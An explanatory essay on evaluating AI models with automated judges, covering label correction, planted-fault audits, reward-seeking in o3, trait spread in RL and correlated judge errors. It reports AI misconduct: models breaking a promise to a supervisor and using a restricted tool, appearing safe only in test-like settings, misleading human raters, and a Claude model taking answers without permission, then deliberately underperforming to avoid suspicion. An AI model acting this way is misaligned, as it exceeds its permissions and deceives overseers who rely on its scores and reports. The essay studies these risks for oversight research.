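Suppose an automated judge marks 4% of 100,000 chatbot replies as harmful. People label a random 1,000 of them and mark 55 as harmful, while the judge marks 40 of the same replies. The judge's rate is 1.5 percentage points too low in the sample, so the corrected rate for all 100,000 replies is 5.5%.

The human labels alone would also have given an estimate of 5.5%, but a less precise one. If the judge missed 20 harmful replies in the sample and wrongly flagged five, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 0.5 points, compared with 0.7 for the human labels alone. People would have to label about 2,100 replies to get the same precision without the judge. A more accurate judge would save more labeling, but without any human labels nobody would know how accurate it was.

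This method treats the human labels as correct, and they often aren't. When people re-examined disputed labels on news summaries, they agreed with the models in most cases. If the human labels are noisier than a good judge's, correcting the judge towards them will make the results worse.

An outcome or a formal check can sometimes replace the labels. Parole records show who reoffended, and Lean's kernel checks whether a proof is valid. Safety researchers can also create an answer key by planting a fault. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) hid unwanted behaviours in the instructions of AI models and trained another model to find them. Nobody had to label the behaviours afterwards because the researchers already knew what they were.

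At first, they rewarded the auditor for finding worrying behaviour or for correctly identifying the planted behaviour, and it learned to make up alarming findings or state conclusions it hadn't established. Rewards based on comparing two investigations worked better. They also had to include models with nothing to find, to keep false alarms low. The resulting auditor, based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6.

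Planting faults doesn't entirely remove the need for people. A model judge compared the investigations, so somebody has to check that judge too. The faults are also limited to those researchers thought of, and real misbehaviour may look different. The need for labels is therefore a reason to keep experts who write criteria, design answer keys and settle difficult cases, but not most of the people who now label items in bulk.

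### Models that learn what the judge wants

Students may write differently if a program will grade their essays, and an AI model can also adapt to its grader. Developers often train models with reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the model learns to work out what its grader rewards, its good scores may no longer show that it does what its developers want.

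It is hard to test whether a model is trying to please its grader or to do the job properly, because its behavior is identical in both cases whenever the grader rewards proper work. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run without safety training, and made two copies of each version.

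They then trained the copies on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. One copy read that graders reward one style of code while users or developers prefer another. The other copy read the reverse. The researchers didn't put these preferences in the prompt, because a model might disbelieve them or recognise a test. In a companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), they define the result as:

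grader gap = share of code in style A when the grader prefers A − share in style A when the grader prefers B

The gap ranges from 100 percentage points for a model that always obeys the grader to −100 for one that always sides with the other party, and it is about zero if neither party's preference affects the model. Across a set of coding tests, the gap tended to grow over the training run. The models' preference between the other parties, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little, so they weren't simply becoming more obedient to everyone.

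In the most worrying test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

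A tester who saw only the 9% might conclude that the late version was more honest than the early one. The early version's figures call for some caution, because reading either set of documents made it break far fewer promises, presumably by drawing attention to honesty. But Højmark and colleagues also checked their measure on a model that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests. Its average grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

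The result may not apply to every model. In a project for a training course, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and didn't find it. One project on one model can't overturn the o3 result, and Olmo 3 probably had much less of this training, but the failed reproduction is a good reason to measure the tendency in each model instead of assuming it.

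### Why such a trait can spread

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., December 2026) presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. A trait can spread without anyone rewarding it directly if it tends to occur alongside behaviour that scores well.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, which biologists use to study natural selection. In a simple version where training copies each attempt in proportion to its reward:

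change in the trait's share = covariance of trait and reward ÷ average reward

Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 20% of attempts. Those attempts earn 0.7 on average and the others earn 0.5, so the average reward is 0.54. The covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.032. Dividing this by 0.54 shows that the share of attempts in which the model thinks about its grader rises by about 6 percentage points, to 26%. If the rewards stay the same, the share reaches about 88% after ten rounds.

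Real training adjusts a model's internal numbers rather than copying attempts, but the equation closely tracked the trait in a small simulated learner. The paper also found that a trait couldn't spread if it never appeared.

Van der Weij and colleagues' framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work on every task, such as seeking reward. If a model's 1,000 rounds of practice all involve one task, a trick that works only on that task has 1,000 chances to earn a reward. If the rounds are split evenly across 100 tasks, each such trick has ten chances, while working out what the grader rewards can succeed in all 1,000. An earlier mathematical model, *Physics of RL*, made the same prediction. This is awkward for developers, because varied training is also how they make models broadly useful.

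Scores may not reveal that a model has learned a shortcut. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, models in controlled experiments learned shortcuts such as appearing safe only in situations that looked like tests. In some cases, their normal scores held steady or improved as the shortcut spread. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* compares a model's work to a Potemkin village when the model tries hard to make things look good.

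### When judge and judged make the same mistakes

An automated judge can miss a model's errors even if the model wasn't optimized to fool it. If the two learned from similar data, they may have the same blind spots.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which ten are wrong. Its judge is right about 95 of them, but its five mistakes are all wrong answers that it accepts because it believes the same false things as the model. A person who is right about only 80, with mistakes spread evenly over good and bad answers, will accept just two of the wrong answers. The person catches more faults despite being much less accurate overall. (The person also rejects 18 good answers, so a developer would want both judges, not just the person.)

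Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, far more often than if their mistakes were independent. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that model judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves.

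Using another company's model as the judge therefore helps less than it seems. The usual agreement tests may not reveal the problem either, because a judge can agree with people on average and still miss the faults that the model it is judging tends to have.

### People can be fooled too

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models with rewards based on human approval, then gave people a few minutes to check each answer. The training made people more likely to approve answers but didn't make the answers more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 18 points on programming tasks.

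Models may also anticipate human checks. Højmark and colleagues cite a case in which a Claude Mythos model obtained the correct answers to a task without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

People judge much more accurately with the right help. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked people questions about stories they couldn't read. Two copies of a model argued for opposite answers and quoted the story. People picked the right answer 88% of the time after reading the debate, and 60% of the time without help. Models acting as judges also improved, from 48% to 76%. But in these debates one side argued for the correct answer, and a developer can't count on that if both copies share the same false belief.

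The risk that models will adapt to their judges is a reason to keep some judges, human or machine, out of training. If a human grader's scores feed back into training, the model can learn to satisfy that grader too. An automated test can stay useful for longer if developers never train against it. People have an advantage mainly because their mistakes are less likely to match the model's. That is a good argument for keeping human auditors who choose their own questions and whose findings the developer doesn't turn into rewards, but a much weaker one for keeping people who apply the same written rules as the automated judge.
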